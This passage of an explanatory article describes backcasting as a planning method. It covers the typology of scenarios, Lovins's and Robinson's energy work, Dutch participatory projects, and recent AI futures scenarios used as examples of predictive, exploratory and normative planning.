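# Backcasting: planning backward from a desired future, from energy policy to advanced AI

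## Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

Backcasting is a planning method in which people describe a future they want, then work backward to the steps that would lead there from the present. John B. Robinson, working in Canada, coined the term in 1982 for the analysis of energy policy. Researchers have since applied the method to transport, water, farming and city planning. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) identifies 753 papers from 1973 to 2022 that mention it. More recently, people worried about advanced AI have started to plan in a similar way.

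Backcasting belongs to futures studies, a loose field whose members ask what will happen, what could happen, and how someone could reach a chosen goal. WikiEducator's *Backcasting explained* gives a simple example, road traffic, that can illustrate all three questions. An agency that asks what will happen might project from past growth that traffic will rise 50% in ten years. It could instead ask what might happen, and work out how well the roads would handle traffic if most office staff stayed at home or if a large employer moved in. Or it could choose a goal, such as 20% less traffic than today, and ask how to reach it. Each answer is a story or a set of figures about a future year, so readers easily mistake one for another.

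### Six types of scenario

In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) reviewed nine earlier typologies of futures studies before proposing their own, which is now widely used. Several of the nine build on a division into probable, possible and preferable futures. Börjeson and colleagues kept the three-way division but based it on what the user of a scenario needs to know. They used "scenario" broadly, to cover descriptions of a future state, accounts of the developments that lead to it, and forecasts, though they conceded that Kahn and Wiener, two pioneers of scenario writing, would have objected to including forecasts.

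Predictive scenarios describe what users should expect, exploratory scenarios describe what could happen, and normative scenarios describe how someone could reach a set target. Each kind has two subtypes. The traffic examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Kind | Subtype | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the likeliest development unfolds? | Traffic grows by 50% in ten years |
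| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if some specified event occurs? | Traffic with, and without, a national road toll |
| Exploratory | External | What can happen to factors outside the user's control? | Home working spreads, or fades away |
| Exploratory | Strategic | What can happen if the user acts in a certain way? | The range of results if the city charges drivers to enter the centre |
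| Normative | Preserving | How can the user reach the target by adjusting the present situation? | Retimed signals and dearer parking cut traffic by 20% |
| Normative | Transforming | How can the user reach the target when the prevailing structure blocks the necessary changes? | The city rebuilds its suburbs so that people can live without a car |

Whether an exploratory scenario is external or strategic depends on whom it is for. *Managing uncertainty*, a review of food system modelling, distinguishes the two by whether the people the analysts write for control what the scenario explores. A scenario about a national road toll is external for a city council, which can't set the toll, but strategic for a transport minister, who can.

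"Normative" has a narrower meaning in scenario planning than in moral philosophy. Kishita and colleagues point out that a normative scenario requires only a target, whereas calling a future preferable requires somebody to value it. An engineer can, for example, work out how a country might reach zero emissions without taking a view on whether it should.

### Where backcasting belongs

Robinson (1990), quoted in *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014), wrote that backcasting differs from other analyses in its concern with how people can attain desirable futures, regardless of which futures are likely. That puts it among the normative scenarios but does not distinguish it from ordinary planning, which also has goals. In the view of Kishita and colleagues, backcasting applies only where reaching the goal requires structural change, because present trends lead somewhere else.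 In one of the three methods they compare, which Höjer developed with others, analysts check whether the goal looks reachable within existing structures. If it does, as when a city can cut its traffic with better signals, they should plan in the usual way.

Backcasting is therefore a way of producing transforming scenarios. The planner specifies an end state, the condition of the world that the plan aims for, and reasons backward to a pathway, the sequence of events and decisions that links the present to that end state. The pathway includes milestones, which are observable intermediate conditions. Some researchers apply the word "backcasting" only to the backward-looking step, but Kishita and colleagues disagree, arguing that describing the future is as much a part of the method as the path.

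The restriction to structural change also explains why a forecast cannot serve the same purpose. Forecasting relies on past patterns, so it needs a system that stays fairly stable over the period in question. The planner intends to end that stability by changing the system's structure.

### Three accounts of the future of AI

Advanced AI now has a prominent document of each kind, and these documents share some vocabulary. *Superintelligence* means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or society intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and have no sure way to check what a system has learned. *Compute* means the specialised chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI. More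 compute makes a system more capable but costs more, while better algorithms get more out of the same chips. *Verification* is how the parties to an agreement, such as two governments that have promised to limit their AI projects, check each other's compliance.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) is an example of a predictive scenario. In instalments covering a few months or less, it follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up AI research until, during 2027, they surpass all humans at all tasks. *AI 2027* presents this story as a "best guess" based on extrapolated trends, war games and expert feedback, which makes it a forecast, although it has two alternative endings, human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

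*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the Government Office for Science wrote to help British officials plan, is an example of the exploratory kind. Its five scenarios range from Slow Burn, in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It also leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government, so these are external scenarios for a British official.

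*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a normative scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". It belongs with the transforming scenarios because the plan requires two rivals to stop racing.

### Why the kinds blur

The typology sorts the three documents easily enough, but it works less well on the individual sentences in them. Börjeson and colleagues accept that a single study can contain several types of scenario, and a normative study will almost inevitably include predictions.

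Damsø and colleagues' own study, an energy plan for the Danish region of Zealand, illustrates this with numbers. The target was to supply the region entirely from local renewable energy by 2050. To test whether this was possible, the researchers first projected that demand would rise from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050 if nothing was done to limit it. They then estimated that savings and efficiency measures could cut the 2050 figure to 75, and that the region would have about 129 petajoules of renewable resources. On these estimates, local resources would more than cover demand with the savings but fall 58 petajoules short without them. The target is a choice, but whether the region can reach it depends on a forecast of demand and a what-if estimate of savings, so a large error in either would undermine the plan.

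Quantities of energy do not react to a plan, but governments, companies and voters react to one another, and a plan that needs their cooperation has to assume how they will react. The AI Futures Project's case for delay relies on a what-if prediction, its belief that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action. A reader who commented on the announcement noticed another prediction in the scenario, that by 2028 American political leaders will have come to see AI as a race to superintelligence with China. The reader doubted that politicians think that way or soon will. Whether or not that doubt is justified, it is an objection to a forecast, and someone who shared all of the project's goals could still raise it.

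Exploratory work can also contain predictions. The Government Office for Science states that its scenarios are not predictions, but its key findings include that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that it expects the market for the most advanced systems to stay highly concentrated. These claims describe what all or most of the scenarios have in common. An official who finds the same feature in all five contrasting futures will reasonably treat it as a forecast.

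Predictions can also blur the line between scenario types, because they can change what people do. Suppose the road agency builds lanes to match its figure of 50%. The new lanes make driving easier and traffic fills them, so the forecast comes true partly because the agency acted on it. Kishita and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer backcasting for problems caused by current trends, since forecasting those trends risks entrenching them.

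Forecasts can also defeat themselves. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. If it had frightened governments into slowing AI development, the events it describes would have come later than predicted because the warning had worked. *AI Scenarios 2030* partly avoids this problem by leaving out UK policy. Its intended readers are British officials, who can test a decision against scenarios that do not already assume one. The solution is only partial because other governments can read the document too.

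A normative scenario is written to influence its readers. *Backcasting* (Blog of the APA, 2026) points out that a scenario becomes more likely if enough people work towards it. The AI Futures Project seems to have something similar in mind when it calls its plan "plausible enough to aim for", which is partly a claim about probability and partly an appeal to readers.

### What counts as success

A forecast succeeds if it matches what happens. A common measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)² over many questions, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, predictions on yes-or-no questions about AI scored 0.207, according to figures cited in an essay on scenario planning by the AI research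 group Convergence Analysis. That is better than always answering 50%, but not by much. The group concludes that forecasting alone cannot guide AI policy and that planners should also test their strategies against several futures.

A single long story is harder to score than a list of questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, credits it with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026. Alexander is an interested party, and the prediction comes from the part of the story that its writers considered better grounded. The boldest claims are about 2027, which had not yet begun at the start of December 2026. If they fail to come true that year, that may be only weak evidence against the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a climb from near-expert to superhuman research that takes roughly a year, but thought it plausible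 that it could go about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

Exploratory scenarios should be judged by how well they prepare people for different futures, not by how often they come true. An ordinary forecast is supposed to describe a likely outcome, but OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a section of an online textbook, notes that each scenario in a set may have a low probability. The Government Office for Science drew up its original set in 2023 from five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes. It removed the incoherent combinations from the 32 possible ones, which left 13, and had experts vote for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the five they thought most likely. Such a set succeeds if a department finds that its policy fails in one of the futures and repairs the policy in time, but it fails if events take a course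 for which none of the five scenarios had prepared anyone.

Normative scenarios have to meet other demands. *Target-seeking (normative) scenarios*, guidance from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, presents them as a tool for examining whether alternative pathways to a goal are viable and effective. Convergence Analysis sets more specific requirements for "theories of victory", AI strategists' term for accounts of how humanity might avert an existential catastrophe. They should be plausible, give people some guidance on what to do, and describe safety that lasts. The third requirement is easy to underrate because small annual risks accumulate. If a plan holds the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Such a plan could go as intended and still end badly, and a critic can find the flaw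 today by examining the end state.

None of these tests depends on whether the described future arrives. A backcast is a conditional claim that the end state will follow if certain actors take certain steps. If no treaty is signed and a company builds superintelligence in 2031, the world described in *AI 2040* will not have come about, but nobody will have learned whether its treaty would have worked. It would count against the plan if Washington and Beijing took the steps and superintelligence came early anyway, or if someone showed, even before 2040, that one of the steps is infeasible because real governments and companies could not carry it out as fast as the plan requires.

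## How backcasting began in energy policy

In the early 1970s, American energy planning usually started with a forecast. Government agencies, utilities and oil companies estimated how much energy the country would use decades ahead, mostly by extending past growth, then worked out how many mines, wells and power stations it would take to supply it. According to Berkeley Lab, a government research centre, the Interior Department projected in 1972 that energy use would grow 3.6% a year and reach 201 exajoules (about 190 quadrillion British thermal units, or quads) in 2000. The country was using about 75 quads a year in the mid-1970s. Electricity forecasts rose even faster. The journalist Alexis Madrigal told Grist, an environmental magazine, that people were projecting growth of 6% or 7% a year. At 7%, consumption grows more than sevenfold in thirty years.

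Amory Lovins, a physicist who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain, objected to the whole procedure. In *Energy Strategy*, a 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Lovins pointed out that official forecasts as recent as 1972 had ignored both conservation and the effect of prices on demand. Planners who ignore both take demand as given and plan only the supply. Other policies then helped the forecasts come true, a process Lovins called "extrapolating trend into destiny by self-fulfilling prophecy". Utilities offered discounts to large users, and governments used subsidies and regulation to keep energy cheaper than the cost of new supply. People used more energy as a result, which seemed to confirm that the new power stations had been necessary.

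The prophecy was no longer self-fulfilling once new supply became expensive. Lovins estimated that delivering the equivalent of one more barrel of oil a day took a few thousand dollars of investment in the 1960s, but $200,000 to $300,000 for nuclear electricity ordered in 1976. Utilities that built nuclear stations had to raise their prices, so customers used less electricity and the utilities struggled to pay for the new capacity. William Hogan, an energy modeller, accepted in *Predictions, Prescriptions, and Policy* that Lovins's criticism of formal models was largely accurate, including the complaint that they adapted badly when electricity prices began to rise after years of slow decline.

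### Lovins's two paths

Lovins contrasted two ways the United States could develop over the following fifty years. The "hard path" continued existing policy. By 2000 it would require 450 to 800 nuclear reactors, 500 to 800 large coal-fired power stations and at least 1,000 new coal mines. Most official projections put energy use that year at 130 to 170 quads, or growth of 2.3% to 3.5% a year. On the "soft path", energy use would grow by 1% a year to about 95 quads in 2000, then gradually decline. Small-scale renewable sources would supply virtually all energy by 2025.

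Lovins estimated how much energy people would need by starting from what they used it for. About 58% of the energy that reached American users provided heat and 38% provided motion, mostly in vehicles. Only about 8% went to uses that required electricity, such as lighting, electronics and industrial motors. Yet electricity already met 13% of needs, and a power station burns about three units of fuel to make one unit of electricity. Heating a house with electricity therefore wasted most of the fuel, when insulation and a rooftop solar collector could keep it warm. Lovins thought the country could double its energy efficiency by shortly after 2000, with little change in how people lived.

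Lovins wrote that the soft path "works backward from a strategic goal" to determine what people must do, and when, to get there. Renewable sources could not replace oil and gas at once, so Lovins proposed using cleaner ways of burning coal in the meantime. The coal technology had to suit the renewable systems that would follow. A neighbourhood heating system with a shared hot-water tank could start on coal and later switch to solar collectors, but a giant coal-to-gas plant could not. Lovins estimated that converting a whole country's towns to such heating systems would take 30 to 40 years. The deadline for starting a network due for completion in 2025 therefore fell between 1985 and 1995, which someone planning one power station at a time would have no reason to notice.

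Lovins based the end state on a judgement about politics as much as engineering. He believed that large power systems concentrate decisions in a remote technical elite, and would have rejected nuclear power for that reason even if it were clean, safe and cheap. A footnote described the proportions of the two paths as "only indicative and illustrative", but critics still attacked the details. *Soft vs hard energy paths* collected ten of their essays, one of them subtitled "A Path Too Soft to Travel".

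### Sweden's two end states

Sweden had no oil, gas or coal of its own and depended on imported oil for 70% of its energy. A project sponsored by the country's Secretariat for Futures Studies looked for domestic replacements and designed two complete energy systems. *Sweden beyond oil* (Lönnroth, Johansson and Steen, 2019), a reissued account of the project, describes both. Nuclear Sweden would run mainly on uranium and Solar Sweden on renewable sources. Both had to support an economy that would double in size by 2015.

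Specifying the systems in full showed what each would require. The energy plantations, for instance, would supply up to 280 terawatt-hours a year but take up 2.9 million hectares, nearly the area of Belgium. The researchers also calculated that the economy could still double if energy became two or three times as expensive, provided that labour productivity grew by 2% a year overall and by 5% in the production of goods. This result helps a government judge how expensive a new system could be before it interfered with other goals.

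The project's book, *Solar Versus Nuclear* (1980), then worked back to propose a programme for the 1980s that would reduce oil use while preserving both options. Lovins had argued that Americans must choose quickly, because committing money and skills to one path would put the other out of reach. The Swedish researchers instead looked for steps worth taking whichever future the country chose. Insulating a house, for example, makes sense whether its heat comes from nuclear or solar energy.

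### Robinson's six steps

Planners had worked from goals before. In the 1960s the futurist Erich Jantsch used the term "normative forecasting" for setting goals for technology, with the Apollo space programme as an example. But Lovins had offered an argument and a pair of graphs, and anyone who wanted to repeat the exercise had to improvise. John Robinson supplied a procedure in *Energy backcasting* (1982), crediting Lovins's "backwards-looking analysis" as the starting point. It has six steps:

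1. Set the goals and constraints.
2. Describe how the country produces and uses energy now.
3. Outline the economy of the final year.
4. Work out how much energy that economy would need.
5. Find a supply that would meet the need.
6. Draw out the implications, including the policies required.

Robinson treated the third step as central. Lovins's critics could say that 95 quads was just a low number he liked. An analyst who first describes the houses, factories and journeys of the future economy has to derive the number from that description, so critics can dispute specific assumptions. Robinson wanted governments to compare the feasibility and the social, environmental and political consequences of several futures, not to treat the result as a blueprint.

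An invented country can illustrate the arithmetic. It uses 100 units of energy a year, 90 of them from fossil fuels, and its government wants to stop using fossil fuels within 40 years without turning to nuclear power or imports. If the economy grows by 1.5% a year, it will be 1.81 times as large in the final year and would need 181 units at today's efficiency. The country's analysts estimate that its renewable resources could provide only about 80. They then judge how far efficiency could improve in buildings, transport and industry, and arrive at a demand of 75.

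| | Now | Year 40 | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 40 | 25 | −0.38 |
| Transport | 30 | 20 | −0.25 |
| Industry | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Total demand** | **100** | **75** | **−0.63** |
| Fossil fuels | 90 | 0 | −2.25 |
| Wind | 4 | 30 | +0.65 |
| Solar | 1 | 25 | +0.60 |
| Biomass | 5 | 20 | +0.38 |

Total energy use has to fall by only 0.63 units a year, but the economy is growing, so the energy used per unit of output has to fall by 2.2% a year for four decades. The country must also add about 1.6 units of renewable supply each year. If the government waits ten years to act, the required rates rise to 2.9% and 2.2 units a year.

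The policies follow from how long equipment lasts. If a gas boiler runs for 20 years, shops must sell the last one by year 20. If a car lasts 15 years, dealers must sell the last petrol car by year 25. A coal-fired power station that lasts 40 years should not open unless the government is prepared to close it early. To reduce demand in buildings, the government needs a stricter building code and enough trained workers to insulate old houses. The plan also provides a milestone of 42.5 units from renewable sources by year 20, assuming a straight-line path. If they supply only 30 by then, the government is behind.

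An energy plan can balance total supply and demand and still provide much of the supply in an inconvenient form. Damsø and colleagues found this in the plan for the Danish region of Zealand, which balances once savings are counted. Their design for 2050 produced 41.6 petajoules more electricity than the region needed, especially from onshore wind, while 58% of the bioenergy had to be converted to gas for vehicles, industry and the power plants that would cover gaps in wind and solar output.

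An emissions target also doesn't determine how much energy people will use. Mander, Bows and colleagues (2008), in *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios*, used a version of Robinson's method to study how Britain could cut carbon dioxide by 60% by 2050. The country was using the equivalent of about 170 million tonnes of oil a year. Their scenarios met the target with annual energy use ranging from 90 million to 330 million tonnes, depending on how much low-carbon supply they assumed. They noted that both earlier British backcasts had described an energy system for 2050 without fully describing how the country would get there.

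### From calculation to learning

Robinson's later papers paid more attention to the people who use backcasts. The 1988 paper, "Unlearning and backcasting", was about how established views of the future constrain institutions. A department that has spent years planning for growth in demand tends to see a low-energy future as unrealistic, whatever the calculations show. Robinson thought its staff had to unlearn some of their assumptions before they could judge an alternative fairly, and wanted a wider group of people to take part. Lovins had already described why the established view lasts. Experts whose work depends on a demanding technology have little time to study the alternatives, and the government agencies that run energy programmes swap staff with the agencies that make policy.

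The philosopher Cliff Hooker hoped backcasting would help correct such biases. In *Towards a Philosophy and Practice of Energy Policy Making*, he called a policy process "objective" if its design removes ignorance, bias and error, and proposed that governments form policy by backcasting from several possible goals. Using several goals matters because analysts who work back from only one replace the utility's preferred future with their own.

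*Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) extended the method beyond energy. It recommended backcasting for studying environment and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead, and suggested how to include natural systems as well as human ones. The revised procedure still had six steps, but a general "scenario analysis" replaced the separate studies of energy demand and supply. Analysts also had to list the exogenous variables, which the plan takes as given, such as population growth or world oil prices. This small change is very useful because it separates what the planners intend to change from what they only hope will turn out well.

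By 2003 Robinson was presenting backcasting as a form of social learning. In the early energy studies, experts had chosen the desirable future before the analysis began. In the Georgia Basin Futures Project, a five-year study of the region around Vancouver, participants chose how they wanted the region to develop, and a computer model showed them the consequences for 2040. They could then revise their choices and try again. Someone who asked for more roads and cleaner air would see how far the two were compatible.

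In *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006) drew on their own work on the project to identify a weakness in this approach: backcasting "is often weakly linked to policy-making in the present". People can learn a great deal from designing the year 2040 without learning what to do now. They proposed that backcasting should end like an ordinary decision, with policymakers listing their objectives, devising policies to meet them and comparing the trade-offs.

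### What became of the soft path

Fifty years after Lovins's article, the two graphs can be compared with what happened. Energy use in 2000 is the easiest comparison because so many people had estimated it. Berkeley Lab puts the actual figure at 105 exajoules, or about 100 quads.

| Estimate for the United States in 2000 | Quads |
|---|---|
| Interior Department, 1972 | 190 |
| Most official projections, as Lovins reported them in 1976 | 130–170 |
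| Institute for Energy Analysis, June 1976 | 101–126 |
| Lovins's soft path, 1976 | 95 |
| Actual use | about 100 |

Lovins's soft path came far closer to actual energy use than the official projections, which were roughly 30% to 70% too high. In a retrospective for Trellis, a sustainability publication, he calculated that the soft path had been at most 4% below actual use. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us*, found that most long-term forecasts from 1950 to 1980 were too high. Forecasters had not foreseen how much more efficient the American economy would become in response to the oil embargoes of the 1970s.

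But some forecasts were accurate. The Institute for Energy Analysis, a research group at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, considered the lower end of its range more probable, and that end was almost exactly right. It had taken account of changes in population and the economy that the standard projections left out. *Energy policies and their consequences after 25 years* reviews the policy recommendations and projections for 2000 in two large American studies from the late 1970s. It finds that the projections differed from what happened, but that the studies overall have held up very well. The mistake was to extend old trends, and careful forecasters could avoid it without first choosing a desirable future.

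After 2000, even efficiency gains fell behind the soft path, which implied that the energy used per dollar of output would fall by 72% in 50 years. By Lovins's own count, it fell by 56% in the first 40. Falling at a constant annual percentage rate toward 72%, it would have been down 64% by then.

The supply half of the soft path did much worse. In Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil recalled that Lovins had small renewable sources providing 33% of American energy by 2000. The actual share was far lower. *Missing the Mark on Renewables* (Winters, 2021) reports that as late as 2001, government forecasters expected renewables to provide only 8.1% of the country's electricity in 2020. The actual figure was 19.7%, more than double the forecast but still far from the soft path's target of virtually all energy by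 2025, especially as much of the country's energy use is not electric. The growth also came largely from wind and solar electricity, whereas Lovins had expected a great deal from solar heating and fuel made of plants, and had listed cheap solar cells among the "exotic" technologies that the soft path could do without.

Whether this counts as a failure depends partly on what Lovins was claiming. A writer quoted by RenewEconomy, a clean-energy news site, described the soft path as "more of a 'could/should'" than a forecast. Similarly, Lovins and L. Hunter Lovins later wrote of another set of scenarios that they "are not forecasts of what will happen" (*Energy, Economics and Climate*, 1982). In the 1976 article, Lovins called the growth of soft technologies "plausible and realistic", but only "given aggressive support". The United States did not provide that support on the scale or at the speed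 that Lovins wanted, so the low share in 2000 cannot show that the plan would have failed with it.

A defender who excuses Lovins's inaccurate renewables figure because the country did not adopt the soft path as policy cannot also cite his accurate demand figure as evidence that soft-path policies work. Energy use stayed low partly because oil became expensive. Still, between 1976 and 2000 the American economy more than doubled while energy use rose by about a third. Lovins was therefore right that the economy could grow without energy use growing as before, and analysts who had predicted calamity in that case were wrong. It remains unknown whether any programme could have replaced fossil fuels by 2025.

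Lovins insisted that the hard and soft paths were "mutually exclusive" and that Americans would soon have to choose between them, a claim that did not depend on the country following the plan. In 2000 Americans had about 100 reactors instead of at least 450, and much of the soft path's efficiency, yet they still relied on fossil fuels. RMI, the research institute that Lovins co-founded, acknowledged this combination in 2012. By then a large part of the hard path's supply system had coexisted for decades with demand close to the soft path's, so Lovins had underestimated how long a country could combine the two paths.

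## Participatory backcasting in Sweden and the Netherlands

Experts made the early energy backcasts without many of the organisations that would have had to carry out the plans. During the 1990s, researchers began to bring in companies, ministries, campaign groups and residents. Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, traces this change to the Netherlands, where researchers had taken inspiration from Sweden. Experts still did most of the work in the Swedish transport studies of the period.

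Backcasters still disagree about how much outsiders should do. *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, a note from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, names this as a key difference between current approaches. The British decarbonisation study by Mander and colleagues took a middle course, in which researchers designed the end states and stakeholders (people or organisations that an issue affects or that can affect it) reviewed them.

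### Reasons for taking part

The most practical reason for participation is to gain commitment. A government can plan for people to eat less meat, but food companies have to develop the alternatives and supermarkets have to stock them. Companies that help write the plan may be more willing to put money and staff into it. They also know things the analysts don't, such as what a factory can produce or what customers will refuse to eat.

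Another reason for participation is legitimacy. Pesch and Quist (2010), in *Sustainable Innovation Backcasting and Participatory Decision Making*, argued that ordinary politics handles long-term problems badly because governments think ahead only to the next election and lobbyists put particular interests before the public's. Elections are also a crude way for people to express their preferences. Involving more people in a decision may make it more acceptable as well as better informed.

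Organisers also hope that participants will learn, and are most interested in "higher-order" learning, in which people change how they define a problem or which solutions they will consider. Dutch food technologists, for example, had mostly blamed farming for the environmental burden of food. Working on a backcast made them more aware that processing mattered too.

### The Dutch programme

The Sustainable Technology Development programme ran from 1993 to 2001 with the support of five Dutch ministries. It had a small office outside the government and looked 40 to 50 years ahead. Its founders wanted to show that technology could meet people's needs with a twentieth of the environmental burden.

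They derived this target from the formula *I* = *P* × *A* × *T*, in which environmental impact is the product of population, wealth per person and impact per unit of wealth. They assumed the world's population would double and wealth per person would grow fivefold, and they wanted to halve the total impact. *T* therefore had to fall to 0.5 ÷ (2 × 5), or one twentieth, of its original value. Existing policies covered only the next 5 to 15 years and were expected to bring improvements by a factor of two to five.

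The target depends heavily on the forecast of wealth. If wealth per person only tripled, a factor of 12 would be enough. Leo Jansen, the programme's first director, told Quist that the target was partly a metaphor for the size of the improvement needed. It was still useful because it ruled out projects that would only make existing technology a little cleaner.

### Replacing meat

One of the programme's projects looked for an alternative to meat. The Netherlands had a large livestock industry, whose manure polluted soil and water. In 1992 the programme proposed developing a meat-like product, possibly grown from animal tissue, that people would happily buy instead. Some members of the National Council for Agricultural Research opposed the idea and wanted to improve the livestock industry's finances. The council accepted the topic after much discussion and a change of name, from "alternative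 protein sources" to the more neutral "novel protein foods".

Consultants from Arthur D. Little identified 15 categories of protein source and technology. Three ministries and two companies, Unilever and Gist-brocades, then financed a larger project, which began in 1994 and employed nine research groups. The researchers first ruled out tissue culture and proteins built from scratch in the laboratory, which needed too much energy and were at too early a stage. They then ruled out fungi and seaweed, leaving plants, moulds and single-celled organisms. From these they drew up 18 options and kept seven, which they estimated would have 10 to 30 times less environmental impact than pork.

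Meanwhile, companies, officials, consumer groups and environmentalists met in three workshops to discuss the results. In the project's vision, novel protein foods would replace 40% of Dutch meat consumption by 2035, with a milestone of 5% by 2005. This would require better food technology, a change in how people thought about meat, and a smaller meat industry. The project team turned these requirements into an agenda that included basic research, product development, public information, and regulation to help the new industry grow and the meat industry contract.

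The project involved less backward reasoning than the word "backcasting" suggests. It began with a solution, and the team worked out the 40% vision only after considerable analysis. Researchers then supplied data for a route back from 2035, but Quist found that the resulting timetable came partly from forward projection.

Participants had expected the 5% milestone to be easy. When Quist's study appeared in 2007, sales of meat alternatives were growing by 10% to 15% a year, but their share was still below 5%, so the industry seems to have missed the first milestone. That alone did not make the end state unattainable. If the share was 2% in 2005, for instance, it would have to grow by 10.5% a year to reach 40% by 2035. Sales were already growing that fast, but the growth would have to continue for thirty years.

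### Sustainable households

From 1998 to 2000, the SusHouse project applied the Dutch approach in four other European countries. It kept the factor of 20 but started from what households do, such as eating, washing clothes and heating their homes. In each case, researchers invited stakeholders to a creative workshop and turned their ideas into several scenarios. They assessed the scenarios for environmental gain, economic credibility and consumer acceptance, then held a second workshop to discuss the results and propose next steps.

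The Dutch group working on food produced three visions. Participants agreed that the set was interesting, and they kept all three instead of settling on one. They had much more say over the content than most participants in the protein project, where R&D directors and technical experts had largely fixed the direction in a few early interviews and a meeting.

### A five-step method

Drawing on these projects and on earlier backcasts, Quist and Vergragt (2006), in *Past and future backcasting*, proposed a general method:

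1. Analyse the problem and agree on what the future has to achieve.
2. Develop a vision of that future.
3. Work backward to the changes it would require.
4. Fill in the details and draw up an agenda for action.
5. Persuade organisations to adopt the results and begin the work.

In the first step, organisers can set the requirements as a number, as the Dutch programme did, or as general principles, as the Swedish organisation The Natural Step does with companies. They should also set requirements for the process, such as who takes part, and for the quality of the knowledge it produces. Each step may need several kinds of tools, from workshops to cost calculations. Organisers can return to an earlier step when they learn something new.

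Robinson's procedure ended with the implications for policy, and Quist and Vergragt added a step for getting people to act on them. Quist called the third step, which gives the method its name, the least developed part of the approach, and neither of the two Dutch methods specified tools for it. More recently, Kishita and colleagues found that knowledge of how to backcast was still scattered across individual projects.

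### Swedish images of the future

Swedish researchers usually wrote of "images of the future". Karl Dreborg, one of the method's main theorists there, thought that people's sense of what is possible could be a major obstacle to change, and that a good set of images should widen that sense. He wanted the results to reach political parties, local authorities, companies and the general public. The transport researchers Mattias Höjer and Lars-Göran Mattsson put more weight on testing whether a route was physically and socially feasible, using models and ordinary forecasts to estimate the effect of each measure.

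*Participative backcasting* (Carlsson-Kanyama, Dreborg and colleagues, 2008) describes work with local stakeholders in five European cities to develop several images of household consumption in a sustainable city. The researchers wanted to find ways of inspiring local people to take part, so the project could succeed by its own standard without changing any city's policy. This aim was much more modest than the Dutch programme's. It also favours a different design, because several contrasting images may start a better discussion, even though they don't give anyone a particular plan to carry out.

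### What happened afterwards

Quist's 2007 study is the main evidence on what participatory backcasts lead to. It follows three Dutch projects for up to ten years after they ended. Two were the protein project and the SusHouse study of household food. The third, also from the national programme, looked for ways to combine farming with nature, recreation and water management, and chose the rural area of Winterswijk for a trial.

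Quist interviewed participants and other experts and read project documents to find out what had happened in research, business, government and public interest groups. Activities counted as "follow-up" if they grew directly out of the project and involved some of the same people, and as "spin-off" if the project had influenced them in some other way. Quist also looked for lasting changes in rules and practices, but did not measure whether the environmental burden had fallen, because the visions lay 30 to 50 years ahead.

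| | Protein foods | Rural land use | Household food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1993–1996 | 1994–1997 | 1998–2000 |
| Budget | About €2 million | About €2 million | About €200,000 |
| Organisations taking part | 50–60 | 50–60 | 20–30 |
| Visions | One | One | Three |
| Participants' influence on content | Low to moderate, but high for small groups | Low to moderate, but high for small groups | High |
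| Support from senior managers | Yes | Yes | No |
| People who championed the vision | Two | Two | None |
| Largest later activities | €5–10 million of business research and development | €5–10 million regional programme | Rejected funding proposals |

The protein project led most directly to Profetas, a university research programme that ran from 1999 to 2004 and employed 15 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. In 1995 the national research council wanted to fund multidisciplinary research on an environmental problem, and the chair of the Sustainable Technology Development programme was in the small group that suggested building on that programme's results. Several people from the protein project then helped to design or run Profetas.

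The commercial results are harder to attribute to the project. Gist-brocades, by then part of the chemical company DSM, developed an ingredient from mould protein but postponed its launch in 2004, when a supermarket price war made meat very cheap. The dairy company Campina launched a meat substitute called Valess in 2005 and spent €3 million on marketing it. Campina had sent someone to the project's workshops, and Quist counts Valess as a spin-off. But Campina had bought the patent from an independent inventor, so it might well have launched the product anyway.

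The regional programme in Winterswijk involved 50 to 100 organisations and individuals, and planners in other regions copied the approach. Little came of the household food project. Participants applied for money to continue it, but funders turned them down, and the three visions "faded away".

Even the successful projects produced only what Quist called niche activities, small ventures in a food and farming system that worked much as before. *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011), a later article, is subtitled "from vision to niche".

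Quist concluded that the two successful projects had benefited from a single vision, support from senior managers, energetic champions, participants who contributed money or staff, and a strong focus on follow-up. Participants in both had also come to agree on some questions, whereas those in the household project had learned only as individuals. These explanations are plausible, but because the successful projects had all of these advantages and the household project had none, it's impossible to tell from the three cases which ones mattered. The successful projects also had ten times the budget, which Quist treated as a necessary condition and left out of the list of factors.

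Of the three projects, the one in which participants had the most influence over the content led to almost nothing, and participants had little control over the process in any of them. This is surprising because many advocates expect people to support a plan more strongly if they have more control over it. At least in these cases, giving a few well-placed people a large say early on seems to have been more useful.

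### Who is invited

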